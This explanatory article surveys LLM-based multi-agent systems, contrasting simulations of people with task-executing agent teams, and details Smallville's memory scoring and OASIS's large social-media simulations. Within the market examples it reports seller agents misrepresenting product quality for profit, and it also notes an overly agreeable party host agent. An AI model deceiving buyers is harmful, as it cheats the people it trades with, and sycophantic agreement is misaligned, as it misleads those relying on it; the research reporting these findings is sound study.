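# LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems: Designs for Simulation and Designs for Task Execution

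## What LLM multi-agent systems are and the two purposes they serve

A multi-agent system based on large language models (LLMs) is software in which two or more programs, each driven by an LLM, act in a shared environment or exchange messages. These systems became common from 2023 onwards and have two main purposes, though both kinds use the same parts. In a simulation-focused system, the agents stand for shoppers, voters, firms or other actors, and researchers run it to learn how those actors behave together. In an application-focused system, the agents split up a job, such as writing software or arranging a purchase, to get it done. Surveys also use the terms "world simulation" and "problem solving" for these purposes.

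### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks a likely token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until it has a reply. The model cannot look up a price or send an offer on its own, and it retains no information from one call to the next.

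*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompt (the text the model receives), reads the reply, carries out any action the reply names, and puts the result into the next prompt. By the book's definition, an agent acts, observes the effect and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next.

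Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations, given here with simplified symbols:

aₜ = π(hₜ)  
oₜ = E(aₜ)  
hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and h₀ contains only its instructions. The decision function π is the language model, which reads the history, writes some reasoning and selects an action a. The environment E returns an observation o, and the harness appends a and o to the history.

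Suppose a buyer agent is instructed to get a laptop for at most $1,200. Its first action is to search the listings, and the resulting observation is one laptop at $1,000 with fourteen reviews. The model reasons that there is room to bargain because two reviewers complained about the battery, and it offers $800. The seller's answer, $950, becomes the next observation. If the history grows longer than the model can take in, the harness has to cut it, which can remove the beginning of a long negotiation.

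### Several agents: S = (A, E, C, Ω)

Kim and colleagues describe a whole system as a set of agents A, an environment E, a communication structure C and an orchestration policy Ω. The system is single-agent if A contains one agent and multi-agent if it contains more. A program that rereads and corrects its own answer is still one agent by this definition, because all its reasoning runs through a single sequence. Several agents can share one model, each with its own loop, instructions and history. For example, in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran both the buyers and the sellers of an online marketplace on GPT-4o.

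Now add two more agents to the laptop buyer. For this small invented market the letters stand for the following:

- **A** is a buyer, a seller and a reviewer, which writes a review after every sale.
- **E** is everything outside the agents that they can observe or change: the listings, the stock, the reviews already posted, the money in each account and the true condition of each laptop.
- **C** is the rule for who can message whom. Buyer and seller can write to each other. The reviewer hears from the buyer after a sale and never from the seller.
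- **Ω** is the timetable. The seller lists a laptop, the buyer reads the page and bargains for at most ten rounds, the reviewer writes, and the program either stops or starts the next sale.

Kim and colleagues were thinking of teams of agents working on a task, so their Ω also covers how to combine the agents' answers and whether an orchestrator can overrule the others. A market has no answers to combine, so its Ω covers only the order of play and the stopping rule.

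Whether an agent acts as a buyer or a seller depends mostly on the text at the start of its history. That text can give the agent a role, meaning a job within a task. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told their buyer that it was a negotiation assistant, gave it a product and a budget, and asked it to get the lowest possible price. The text can also give the agent a persona, a description that makes it stand for a particular person or kind of person. In *What Makes a Sale?*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) simulated a shop whose buyers were picky or easygoing, sensitive or indifferent to price, and rational or emotional, which makes eight kinds of shopper, not counting gender. One prompt can contain both a role and a persona, and researchers don't use the terms consistently. For example, van Duijn and colleagues use "role" for the persona, the objective and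 the rules of interaction together.

### One market, run for two purposes

Suppose a researcher wants to know how reviews affect prices. She runs the laptop market several hundred times each with reviews visible and with reviews hidden, then compares the average sale prices. The runs produce a price difference, not actual laptop purchases, and that difference is useful only if she has reason to think human shoppers would produce a similar one.

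Her neighbour, who needs a laptop, connects the same three agents to real listings and a real bank account and runs them once. The buyer agent uses reviews of earlier sales to decide which faults to bring up. The output is a laptop and a receipt, and he may never read the transcript, which was all the researcher wanted. The agents, their prompts, the communication structure and the timetable can be identical in both cases.

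What counts as an error depends on the system's purpose. Suppose the buyer agent accidentally reveals that it can spend $1,200, the seller asks for $1,050, and the buyer agrees, although the listed price was $1,000. The neighbour has lost at least $50, but the researcher cannot yet tell whether anything went wrong. If people who reveal their budget also overpay, her simulated market has reproduced a human behaviour. If they don't, its results are misleading, even though every sale went through smoothly. A buyer agent that haggles without mistakes is ideal for the neighbour, but the researcher should be suspicious of it, because human shoppers get tired and settle.

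The $1,050 sale is modelled on what Zhu and colleagues observed. They had nine models bargain with one another over real products (electronic devices, vehicles and houses) at five budget levels, the highest being 120% of the retail price. The prompt told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary. Some revealed it anyway, the sellers moved their offers towards that figure, and the buyers accepted prices above retail. Buyers with generous budgets also bargained less, and the largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly 9%. Zhu and colleagues count all of this as failure, which is right for an agent that spends somebody's money. They did not need to ask whether a rich human customer would have done the same. The failures also depended heavily on the model. The small Qwen2.5-7B went over budget at a rate of 11.76%, compared with 0.53% for DeepSeek-V3. All nine models are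 now old.

Lying shows the contrast more sharply. In the market of Lei and colleagues only the seller knows a product's true quality before the sale, and a seller's profit on one unit is

profit = price(advertised quality) − cost(true quality) − δ × deposit(advertised quality)

The term δ is 1 when a buyer successfully challenges a false claim that the seller backed with a deposit, and 0 otherwise. The price depends on what the seller advertises, while the production cost depends on what the seller actually produces. So without a deposit, a seller who sells a poor product as a good one earns more than an honest seller of good products, by the difference in production cost. If a challenge succeeds, the seller loses the deposit, and lying is then more profitable only if the deposit is smaller than that saving.

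The agents behaved roughly as the formula would suggest. With only buyers' ratings to restrain them, sellers misrepresented quality; with enforced deposits, they did so less. A shopper who met such a seller agent would want it fixed. For Lei and colleagues the cheating was the finding, and sellers too scrupulous to lie would have taught them nothing about deposits. (Prices in their market follow a fixed schedule, so it could not answer the question about reviews and prices. Here too, the purpose decided what the builders left free to vary.)

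A simulation has its own kind of error, which can be found only by comparing its results with an outside standard. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets with a laboratory experiment on human subjects that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011. Under two of the four sets of market rules, human sellers earned on average 2.36 and 2.65 per period. In one version of the simulation, sellers under the same rules lost 0.815 and 1.064, so that version showed losses where the human sellers had made profits.

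Choi and colleagues tested their simulated shop in two ways. In the first test, human annotators compared pairs of outputs and correctly identified which one showed a given trait, such as price sensitivity, in 84% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the model and the trait. In the second, purchases fell as prices rose, as they do in real shops. The second test seems more telling, because the first shows only that readers can recognise a price-sensitive character, not that price-sensitive people shop that way.

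At least one market has served both purposes at once. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and a Claude agent, which bought and sold belongings for them over a company chat system. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. Three more copies of the market ran at the same time purely for study. In two of these copies, some participants were randomly assigned a weaker model. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model was the seller and $38 when the weaker one was, though the $38 sale was never carried out. In the real market, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which Anthropic reports as a sign of how accurately the agent had guessed his taste.

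### The division before language models

The two purposes predate LLMs. Siebers and Aickelin's *Introduction to Multi-Agent Simulation* (2008) repeats a distinction that Luck and colleagues drew in 2005. It separates multi-agent decision systems, where agents must reach joint decisions, for instance through an auction, from multi-agent simulation systems, where agents model a real-world domain.

Simulation with LLM agents grew out of agent-based modelling, in which researchers build a computer model of many simple agents that follow rules, then study the collective result. Siebers and Aickelin trace the technique to John von Neumann's cellular automata of the 1940s, grids of cells that change state according to their own past states and those of their neighbours. The best-known early case is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. Households sit on a grid and move if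 too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even fairly tolerant households end up in segregated districts, although no rule requires segregation. The agents need no intelligence because the model is meant to explain a pattern.

The engineering side of multi-agent systems grew out of distributed artificial intelligence, a field that took shape in the mid-1970s. Researchers in the field wanted to divide a problem among separate programs and combine their solutions. Typically, one program broadcasts a task, the programs able to do it reply with bids, and the first program awards a contract. Engineers have used such agents to schedule factory work and monitor power grid equipment. The owners of an agent that monitors an electrical transformer judge it by whether it detects faults, and the agent doesn't represent a person.

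Researchers who build multi-agent systems for simulation and those who build them for task execution formed separate communities. Niazi and Hussain, in *Agent-based computing from multi-agent systems to agent-based Models* (2017), observe that different parts of the field combine agent design and simulation in completely different ways. Engineers have often used the name "multi-agent system" only for systems that execute tasks, whereas writers on LLM agents now apply it to both kinds. *On Engineering and Emergence* argues that engineers and social scientists build and refine models of self-organising agents in the same way, though engineers do so to make a system with certain properties and social scientists do so to understand a society that has them.

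### What language models changed

In an agent-based model, a programmer writes the rules for the agents' behaviour and must foresee every input those rules respond to. The rules can be elaborate, and Siebers and Aickelin mention some that include a kind of personality. An agent's next state also generally depends only on its own present state and those of the agents it interacts with, as Shalizi notes in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*. An LLM agent responds to its whole recorded history, and its designer can replace the rules with a paragraph of description. For example, where a rule-based buyer could react to a star rating, an LLM buyer can read that the hinge broke after a month and ask for $50 off.

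Some rules remain in LLM-based simulations. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025) describes buyers and sellers of datasets that reason in ordinary language but can only choose from a short list of actions. The restriction was useful because the researchers computed their results from transactions, which limited the damage a false statement in an agent's reasoning could do. However, most sellers settled on the action "do nothing", and prices stopped changing.

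Van Duijn and colleagues name two old obstacles to simulating societies, the difficulty of checking whether behaviour is realistic and the amount of computation required, and think LLM agents are changing the situation. They have a point about realism, since a conversation is easier to compare with a human conversation than a number is with a human being. But nobody can inspect a language model to find out why its buyer settled at $950, as they could with a written rule. LLM agents also need far more computation, because each decision takes at least one call to a very large model, whereas a rule takes a few arithmetic operations.

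In engineered systems, the larger change was in how agents communicate. Older agents needed a message format agreed in advance and could not process messages in any other format. The agents in Anthropic's marketplace found each other, negotiated and closed deals in plain English, without a negotiation protocol. But plain English can leave it unclear what two agents have agreed. When Zhu and colleagues ran their negotiations, they needed GPT-4o to identify the price being offered in each exchange and to judge whether the buyer had accepted it.

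## How surveys classify the systems, and a test for sorting them

The same code for the laptop market could serve a researcher or a shopper, so such systems can't be classified by their code alone. Some surveys classify them by purpose, some by whether the agents play human roles, and some by how much the agents can do unaided. As a result, one survey may call a system a simulation while another calls it a problem solver.

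### Problem solving and world simulation

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, sort systems by motivation into problem solving and world simulation. The problem-solving class includes teams of agents that write software, control robots, run chemistry experiments or debate the answer to a question. The world-simulation class is broader and covers simulations of societies, party games, psychology experiments, economies, recommender systems, public policy and epidemics.

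They then compare the systems on four features. The environment interface is what the agents act on. It can be a sandbox, such as a code interpreter or the rules of a game, or physical, as for robots that pack groceries. Agents that only debate have no environment. Profiling is how agents get their roles or personas. The designer can write them, have a language model generate them, or derive them from a dataset.

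Communication covers whether agents cooperate, debate or compete, which agents can exchange messages, and what the messages contain. Capability acquisition is how agents improve during a run. They receive feedback from the environment, one another or people, and respond by storing memories or revising their goals and plans. A few systems also create new agents partway through.

Guo and colleagues record these features for 31 entries, each usually a single paper from 2023. Some options appear in only one of the two classes. Three simulations derive their agents' profiles from data, one of them from real users in the film-rating dataset MovieLens. No problem-solving system does this, which makes sense because a team of programmer agents doesn't have to resemble particular programmers. Agents compete in six simulations and in no problem-solving system. Human feedback appears only under problem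 solving, in three entries.

The survey's table entries don't always match its text. Guo and colleagues write that simulations often give their agents no feedback, because the researchers want to analyse the results rather than improve the agents. Their example is simulating how something spreads through a population. But their table lists a source of feedback for every simulation, including the one about the spread of emotions.

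### What the communication structures show

Communication structure looks most like a dividing line. In a layered structure, agents sit at different levels and mostly exchange messages with adjacent levels. In a centralised structure, messages go through one coordinating agent or a small group of them. In a decentralised structure, agents message each other directly. With a shared message pool, agents post messages in a common place and subscribe to those relevant to their role.

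Counting the entries in the table of Guo and colleagues gives this result:

| Communication structure | Problem solving (11 entries) | World simulation (20 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | 3 | 0 |
| Shared message pool | 1 | 0 |
| Centralised | 5 | 0 |
| Decentralised | 7 | 13 |
| Not stated | 0 | 7 |

The problem-solving column adds up to more than 11 because five of its entries have two structures. All three layered systems and the one with a shared message pool write software. Every simulation with a stated structure is decentralised.

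A decentralised structure is only weak evidence that a system is a simulation. Of the 24 entries with a stated structure, 13 (54%) are simulations, and of the 20 with a decentralised structure, 13 (65%) are. Excluding the four problem-solving entries that also have a centralised structure raises the share to 13 of 16 (81%), but that is a small sample. A layered or centralised structure is better evidence that a system is for problem solving, though the only layered examples are three software teams.

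The seven simulations without a stated structure include all five simulations of societies, the kind most people would think of first. Guo and colleagues write that decentralised communication is common in simulation, but their table doesn't show whether this is true of simulated societies.

The pattern may also have little to do with purpose. Guo and colleagues explain that software teams are layered because they follow the workflow of human software development, in which one stage hands its work to the next. Players in a party game and customers in a market have no such workflow. In both cases the designers seem to have copied the structure of the human activity. A simulation of an army, for example, would need a chain of command. The count therefore reflects which subjects researchers had chosen by early 2024, and doesn't show that a simulation has to be decentralised or that decentralised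 agents are simulating anything.

### A trading system among the simulations

TradingGPT, one of the 13 decentralised simulations, is probably in the wrong class. It is a team of trader agents that have layered memories and individual characters and debate with each other. The table lists its goal as "improving financial trading", and its full title refers to enhanced trading performance. It is also the only simulation with a physical interface, the label that Guo and colleagues use for agents that act in the real world. People who want to trade better want profitable trades and may have no interest in how human traders behave.

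Guo and colleagues don't explain the placement, but their descriptions of the two classes suggest a reason. They say that problem solving draws on agents' specialised expertise and that simulation draws on their ability to play roles. TradingGPT gives its traders distinct characters, which looks like role-play, and its subject is the economy, which Guo and colleagues treat as a field for simulation. But role-play is only a technique, and both trading firms and economists can use it.

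Developers test trading systems on past prices, which simulates the market. The trader agents are the product being tested and don't represent anyone, so this kind of simulation doesn't justify TradingGPT's current placement. If TradingGPT moves to the other class, the 20 decentralised entries split 12 to 8.

The preceding entry in the table, a marketplace where buyer agents can inspect information before paying for it, has a milder version of the same problem. Guo and colleagues report that this improved the agents' decisions and the quality of their answers. That could be a finding about how information markets work or advice on how to build better agents, and a reader would need to know the researchers' purpose to tell which.

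### Where other surveys disagree

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System*, reviewed 125 papers and also sorted them by purpose. They keep task solving and simulation but add a third class for systems that evaluate or train agents. This changes the classification of ChatEval, a panel of agents that debates the quality of text written by language models. Guo and colleagues put it under problem solving because its agents reach a verdict through debate, whereas Chen and colleagues put it under evaluation because the verdict concerns a model. Both choices are reasonable, since judging text is itself a task, and ChatEval's agents do the judging rather than being evaluated themselves.

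A system that learns to play Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to mislead the other players, is a stronger argument for the third class. Its builders trained the players by reinforcement learning, which rewards moves that lead to good results. Guo and colleagues list it as a game simulation, but the builders wanted to make better agents, not to find out how people play Werewolf or to complete a task that someone needed done. That goal does not fit naturally into either of the two original classes.

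Even with three classes, Chen and colleagues have trouble separating them. Their discussion of measuring task solving includes win rates in Werewolf and human rankings of how agents behave in a simulated town, although they classify the town itself as simulation.

*Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) returns to two classes, "decision-making" and "behavior simulation". The boundary is close to Guo and colleagues', but the names are less helpful because a simulated shopper also makes decisions. CAMEL, a framework in which one agent gives instructions and a second carries them out, is difficult to classify. Sun and colleagues place it under decision-making because the pair can write a program from a user's short request, but *EconSimulacra* (2026), which presents an economic simulation platform, lists it among the frameworks for social simulation.

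Guo and colleagues nearly hold both views. In the longer version of their survey, they discuss CAMEL under software development, but elsewhere they describe it as a tool for producing conversations from which researchers can learn how such agents behave. People have used CAMEL for both purposes, but each survey's classification allows only one, so the surveys can disagree without any of them being wrong.

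The surveys are similarly split on work that generates training data for language models. Sun and colleagues classify a project that simulates social interactions to produce such data as behaviour simulation, presumably because of its method. Chen and colleagues put synthetic training data in their third class because of its purpose.

### When "simulation" means playing a role

The widest disagreement comes from a different sense of the word "simulation". *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) divides its field into three levels. Individual simulation imitates one person or one type of person, without any interaction between agents. Scenario simulation puts a small group of agents in a particular setting with a goal or task. Society simulation models larger and more varied populations to study how they behave.

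Mou and colleagues' scenario level includes MetaGPT and ChatDev, two teams of agents that write software. Guo and colleagues treat both as standard examples of problem solving. Mou and colleagues instead see them as simulations of a software company, because the agents take roles such as product manager and engineer, and ask whether agents can cooperate as people do, or even better. TradingGPT, CAMEL and ChatEval, which are hard to place in other classifications, also fit at the scenario level.

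The word "simulation" then excludes very little, because nearly every team whose agents have job titles would qualify. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) also lists "role-playing and social simulation" as a single way of organising agents, with the product manager and the engineer as examples. But a person who uses MetaGPT to write a program has no reason to care whether its engineer resembles a human engineer. A simulation of a software company should include engineers who misread specifications and put off writing tests, as human engineers do, but a program that writes software should avoid those faults.

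Mou and colleagues capture a tradeoff that the two-way division misses. As simulations move from individuals to societies, they generally include more people, and more varied ones, while the designer models each person in less detail. Anyone who builds a simulation faces this tradeoff, but it is separate from the choice between simulating people and completing a task.

### Ranking systems by agency

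Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, don't sort by purpose at all. They write for social scientists and rank systems on six levels, according to how much the systems can do for themselves:

- Level 0 is a language model used as a tool, with no memory.
- Level 1 keeps up a consistent persona.
- Level 2 pursues a goal in several steps.
- Level 3 plans, uses tools and acts on an environment.
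- Level 4 consists of several agents that divide up work, negotiate or share goals.
- Level 5 is a large population of agents that adapt to one another, so that norms and other collective patterns can emerge.

Level 4 includes systems for both simulation and task execution. It contains Google's AI co-scientist, which formulates and refines biomedical hypotheses, alongside agents that play Werewolf and a study of whether agents in a group conform to the majority. Guo and colleagues classify the conformity study as a simulation in psychology. CAMEL is also at level 4.

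The ranking also separates systems that share a purpose. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai used a language model to repeat classic experiments on simulated participants. Guo and colleagues list this work under world simulation together with Generative Agents, the simulated town mentioned above. Haase and Pokutta reasonably put the experiments at level 2 and the town at level 5, because the simulated participants mostly answer on their own while the townspeople live together and influence each other. A researcher deciding what software to build would find this distinction more useful than the shared label "simulation".

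The levels can hide a change of purpose. Haase and Pokutta illustrate them with email handling. At level 0, the model summarises a message when asked. At level 3, an agent watches the inbox and resolves calendar conflicts, and at level 4, several agents manage the mail of different departments. At level 5, a population of agents simulates how communication flows through an organisation. This last step reads as another increase in ability, but it also replaces an application with a simulation, because the agents now model people dealing with email and no actual message needs an answer.

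### Two questions

Most of these disagreements arise because the surveys classify systems by features that often accompany a purpose, such as job titles, a social subject or a large number of agents. Asking about the purpose directly is more reliable, and two questions are usually enough.

The first is how the output is used. It can support a claim about the people, firms or countries that the agents represent, or it can be used directly as a program, an answer or a trade. *MALBO* (2025) makes a similar distinction between agent-based models and engineered multi-agent systems.

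The second is what would count as an error. As in the laptop market, a simulation goes wrong when it departs from the real phenomenon in a way that matters for the claim, and an application goes wrong when it does its job badly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies nearly this standard, describing social simulation as research that compares agents with human society and task collaboration as research that aims to complete complex tasks. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) covers only agents that stand in for individual people, with results that researchers interpret at the group level, and explicitly excludes task performance.

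The second question is useful because the first can get a vague answer. Researchers can easily promise both insight and better performance in an introduction, but they have to measure something when they evaluate the system. For example, among the benchmarks that Guo and colleagues collected, those for problem solving mostly test planning and reasoning, while those for simulation check agreement with the real world or help researchers analyse the agents' behaviour.

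The answers can change when somebody puts the same code to a new use. Four of the systems above show how the test works.

MetaGPT produces software, and an error means the software doesn't work. Its builders tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of programming problems. It is an application-focused system, and its agents' job titles don't change that classification.

TradingGPT outputs trading decisions, so an error is a bad trade. Human traders sometimes sell in a panic, and a stock market simulation might need agents that do the same. In TradingGPT, panic selling would be a defect, however lifelike. This system is therefore application-focused too, despite its place in Guo and colleagues' table.

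The agents in **WarAgent** represent countries in historical conflicts such as the Second World War. The simulated war is useful only for what it suggests about how such conflicts develop, and an error is behaviour that the real countries would not have shown. WarAgent is therefore a simulation-focused system.

In one table, *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) gives success rates of 45.89% for WarAgent and 33.83% for SWE-agent, which repairs software faults. The two percentages can't be compared, because success for SWE-agent means that the repair works, while for WarAgent it presumably means some kind of agreement with history. By that standard, a run where the countries kept the peace would count as a failure. The standard is imperfect, because a run that departs from what happened may still be right about what could have happened.

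**CAMEL.** If a user asks the two agents for a program, the output is the program and CAMEL is application-focused. CAMEL is harder to classify when a researcher has the agents hold thousands of conversations to study how they behave. Sometimes the agent that should be following instructions starts giving them, which the user would call a fault but the researcher might make the main finding. The researcher is using CAMEL to learn something, as in a simulation, but the agents represent only themselves, so the finding would be about language models rather than people. This use therefore falls outside both classes.

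## How a simulation of people is built and run

Many later simulations use a method from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which built the simulated town that Haase and Pokutta put at their highest level. The town, Smallville, looks like the computer game The Sims and has houses, a café, a pharmacy and a college. It had 25 agents and ran for two simulated days. Every agent ran on GPT-3.5, whose prompt was too short to hold everything an agent had seen, so much of the design serves to select what goes into the prompt before the agent acts. Current models accept far longer prompts, but long prompts still cost more, and irrelevant memories can make a model's responses worse.

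### One time step in Smallville

John Lin, an agent who runs the pharmacy, comes home early, and at 4:56 pm his son Eddy is taking a short walk near his workspace. A server records every agent's location, current action and the object it is using. At each time step, the server sends John a description of whatever is within his visual range. The program adds the observation about Eddy to John's memory stream, a list of everything he has perceived, with the times when the program recorded and last retrieved each entry.

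Next, the program searches the stream for memories that bear on Eddy. It gives each memory a score:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

- **Recency** is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory enters the stream. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
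- **Relevance** compares the memory with the current query. The program turns both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computes their cosine similarity, which is higher for texts with similar meanings.

The program then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so the score is the sum of the three rescaled values. The program adds the highest-scoring memories to the prompt until it is full.

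Suppose only one of two memories can take the last place. One, which the program last retrieved 30 hours ago, is that Eddy likes to walk in the garden while thinking about music. The other, from an hour ago, is that John was walking home. Suppose also that the values in John's stream range from 0.818 (40 hours old) to 1 for recency, from 1 to 9 for importance and from 0.10 to 0.60 for relevance. The table gives each raw value, followed by its rescaled value.

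| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy walks when thinking about music | 0.860 → 0.23 | 3 → 0.25 | 0.55 → 0.90 | 1.38 |
| John was walking home | 0.995 → 0.97 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 1.17 |

The older memory ranks higher because it is about Eddy. A memory loses only 14% of its raw recency in 30 hours, which would hardly affect the sum without rescaling, but rescaling stretches that difference over most of the range from 0 to 1. How fast an agent "forgets" therefore depends on the age of the oldest memory in its stream as well as on the decay rate.

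Some memories are reflections, which are general conclusions the agent has drawn from earlier memories. The program starts a round of reflection when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model reads the 100 latest memories and proposes three questions that they could answer. The program retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes conclusions, citing the memories that support them. These conclusions go into the stream, where they can support further reflections. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, an agent named Klaus picked the dorm neighbour he passed most often if he had no reflections, but picked Maria, who shares his interest in research, if he had them.

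John also has a plan for the day. That morning, the model drafted it in five to eight parts, then divided these into hours and finally into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Plans help keep characters from repeating what they have just done. When Park and colleagues asked the model only what Klaus should do at a given moment, he had lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, since lunch is sensible at each of those times.

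The program now prompts the model with a summary of John's character, the observation, the retrieved memories and the question of whether he should react. The model outputs a suggestion that he ask Eddy about his music, so the program rewrites John's plan from that moment on. It then generates the conversation line by line, using each speaker's memories of the other, until one speaker ends it.

Finally, the system updates the environment. An agent's action is a sentence, such as "making espresso for a customer". The model picks a suitable place by working down a tree of locations from the town to a building and then a room, and ordinary game code moves the agent there. The model also determines the new state of the object the agent is using, so the coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee". The server records the changes, and the next step begins.

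Later work has kept much of this design. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use the three-part score. *Generalized Multi-agent Social Simulation Framework* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added a step between retrieval and action, in which the model lists what it needs to know and extracts only that from the retrieved memories. On a test built from film and television scripts, with GPT-4 as the judge, this memory system had a win rate of 43.9% with the extra step and 25.6% without it, compared with 38.9% for the original design.

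### What the 25 agents did

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents after the two days and removed the parts one after another. They asked 100 people to watch a replay of one agent's life and rank five sets of interview answers from most to least believable. They then converted the rankings into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results.

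| What the agent could draw on | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| None of these | 21.21 |

Access to observations made the largest difference. Crowdworkers who wrote answers in the agents' voices scored 22.95, which was not significantly better than agents with no memory at all. The crowdworkers were a weak comparison, since the researchers had to replace four of the 25 sets of answers for poor quality. The weakened agents also answered from memories that the full design had accumulated, so the test compares how the four versions answered interview questions, not how each would have behaved in its own run of Smallville. Park and colleagues think separate runs would have shown larger differences.

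The best-known result is a Valentine's Day party. The designers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding it at her café, and gave another agent, Maria, a crush on Klaus. Isabella invited people as she met them, and Maria helped decorate and asked Klaus to come with her. After two days, 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party. News that another agent was running for mayor spread from one agent to eight. Whenever an agent said it knew either piece of news, the researchers traced the answer to a conversation in its memory, which rules out lucky guesses.

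Five of the 12 agents who had heard about the party came. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had not added it to their plans. The share of the 300 possible pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74.

The agents also made mistakes. Some walked into shops after closing time, and some entered an occupied single bathroom in the dorm, apparently because they assumed it had room for several people, as dorm bathrooms usually do. Isabella accepted nearly every suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and eventually said that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made her so agreeable. This weakens the party result a little, because invitations spread easily among agents that seldom refuse. The evaluation measured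 whether the agents' behaviour was believable, not whether real neighbours would behave the same way.

### Where personas come from

Park and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph persona for each agent by hand. John's paragraph says that he loves his family, knows the couple next door and likes discussing local politics with his colleague Tom. The program splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories. Writing personas by hand gives the designer close control, but the designer also decides who knows whom before the simulation starts. The method is also impractical for a simulation with a million agents, because nobody could write that many paragraphs.

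*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator of the social media platforms X and Reddit, either has a language model invent its users or derives them from data about real people. For large populations, it draws each user's age, personality type, profession and interests from published statistics, and a language model turns these into a name, a short biography and a backstory. To save resources, it draws the traits independently of each other. Ages and professions can therefore each have the right distribution but be combined wrongly, so the population might include a 19-year-old judge.

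*The Personality Trap* (2026) warns that personas with unlikely mixtures of traits can amplify a model's biases. It also describes a useful check, which is to have a model write personas from real people's answers to a personality questionnaire and see whether the personas give similar answers. Even when each persona is convincing, the group can represent a population poorly. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) points to earlier evidence that simulated people often collapse into an "average persona", which removes the variety that many group effects depend on.

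To reproduce how 198 real posts had spread on X, Yang and colleagues based their simulated users on the real ones. They collected profiles, lists of followed accounts and earlier posts, and had GPT-3.5 use these to write a fuller description of each person. Collecting the data was expensive, so they took posts only from certain hours over three days. Privacy is another obstacle. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) builds personas from records of people's behaviour outside the survey it simulates, and aims to match the distribution of a group's answers, not each person's answers. Its code is public, but the personas linked to individual records are not, because they could help identify the people behind them.

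Mou and colleagues note that some designers define a persona with samples of dialogue instead of a description. The samples convey a character's manner but leave basic facts such as age implicit.

### Which decisions the language model makes

Smallville leaves nearly everything except movement and vision to the language model, including the state of the coffee machine. This makes the town flexible, since a user can declare that a stove is burning and Isabella will turn it off without any code about stoves. It also explains why agents visited closed shops, which a single rule locking the doors at 5 pm would have prevented.

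Other designers give the language model a much smaller role. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market around AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Language models play institutions, such as an AI company's strategy team or a regulator, and make one set of decisions a month. Fixed rules calculate test scores, market shares and the behaviour of 51 groups of consumers. Some facts, such as what a benchmark really rewards, appear in no agent's prompt, so the agents can't use information their real counterparts would lack.

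The rules make it easier to trace why something happened, but they are also assumptions. If a researcher programs how simulated consumers react to misleading scores, she can't learn from them how real consumers react. Dave and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their simulation as a source of hypotheses. They also built a version that replaces the language models entirely with rules. They run that version many times for statistics and run the language-model version fewer times to read the agents' reasons.

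*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) changes only one household in Schelling's model of segregation. That household uses a language model to classify its neighbours, while the others follow the usual rule. Because everything else is held constant, researchers can estimate how this change affects the results and the cost.

A language model seems most useful for decisions that depend on reading text or on situations that nobody could list in advance. Rules are better when the answer is already known, such as closing times, or when part of the simulation must behave the same way in every run.

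### From 25 agents to a million

In a large simulation, the designer has to decide which agents act at each moment. A time step in OASIS represents three minutes, and each user has 24 probabilities of being active, one for each hour of the day. For real users, Yang and colleagues calculated each probability by dividing how often the person posted in that hour by how often the most active user did. When they set every probability to 1, agents acted far too often and the simulated spread of posts no longer followed the real spread.

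The largest run had a million ordinary users and 196 core users, who had many followers. It lasted 60 steps, or three simulated hours. At each step, a core user had a 10% chance of acting and an ordinary user a 1% chance, so about 10,000 ordinary users acted per step. If the draws were independent, an ordinary user had a 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55% chance of never acting, so the million-agent figure probably includes more than half a million agents that never made a decision. That may be realistic, since most people don't post in a given three hours.

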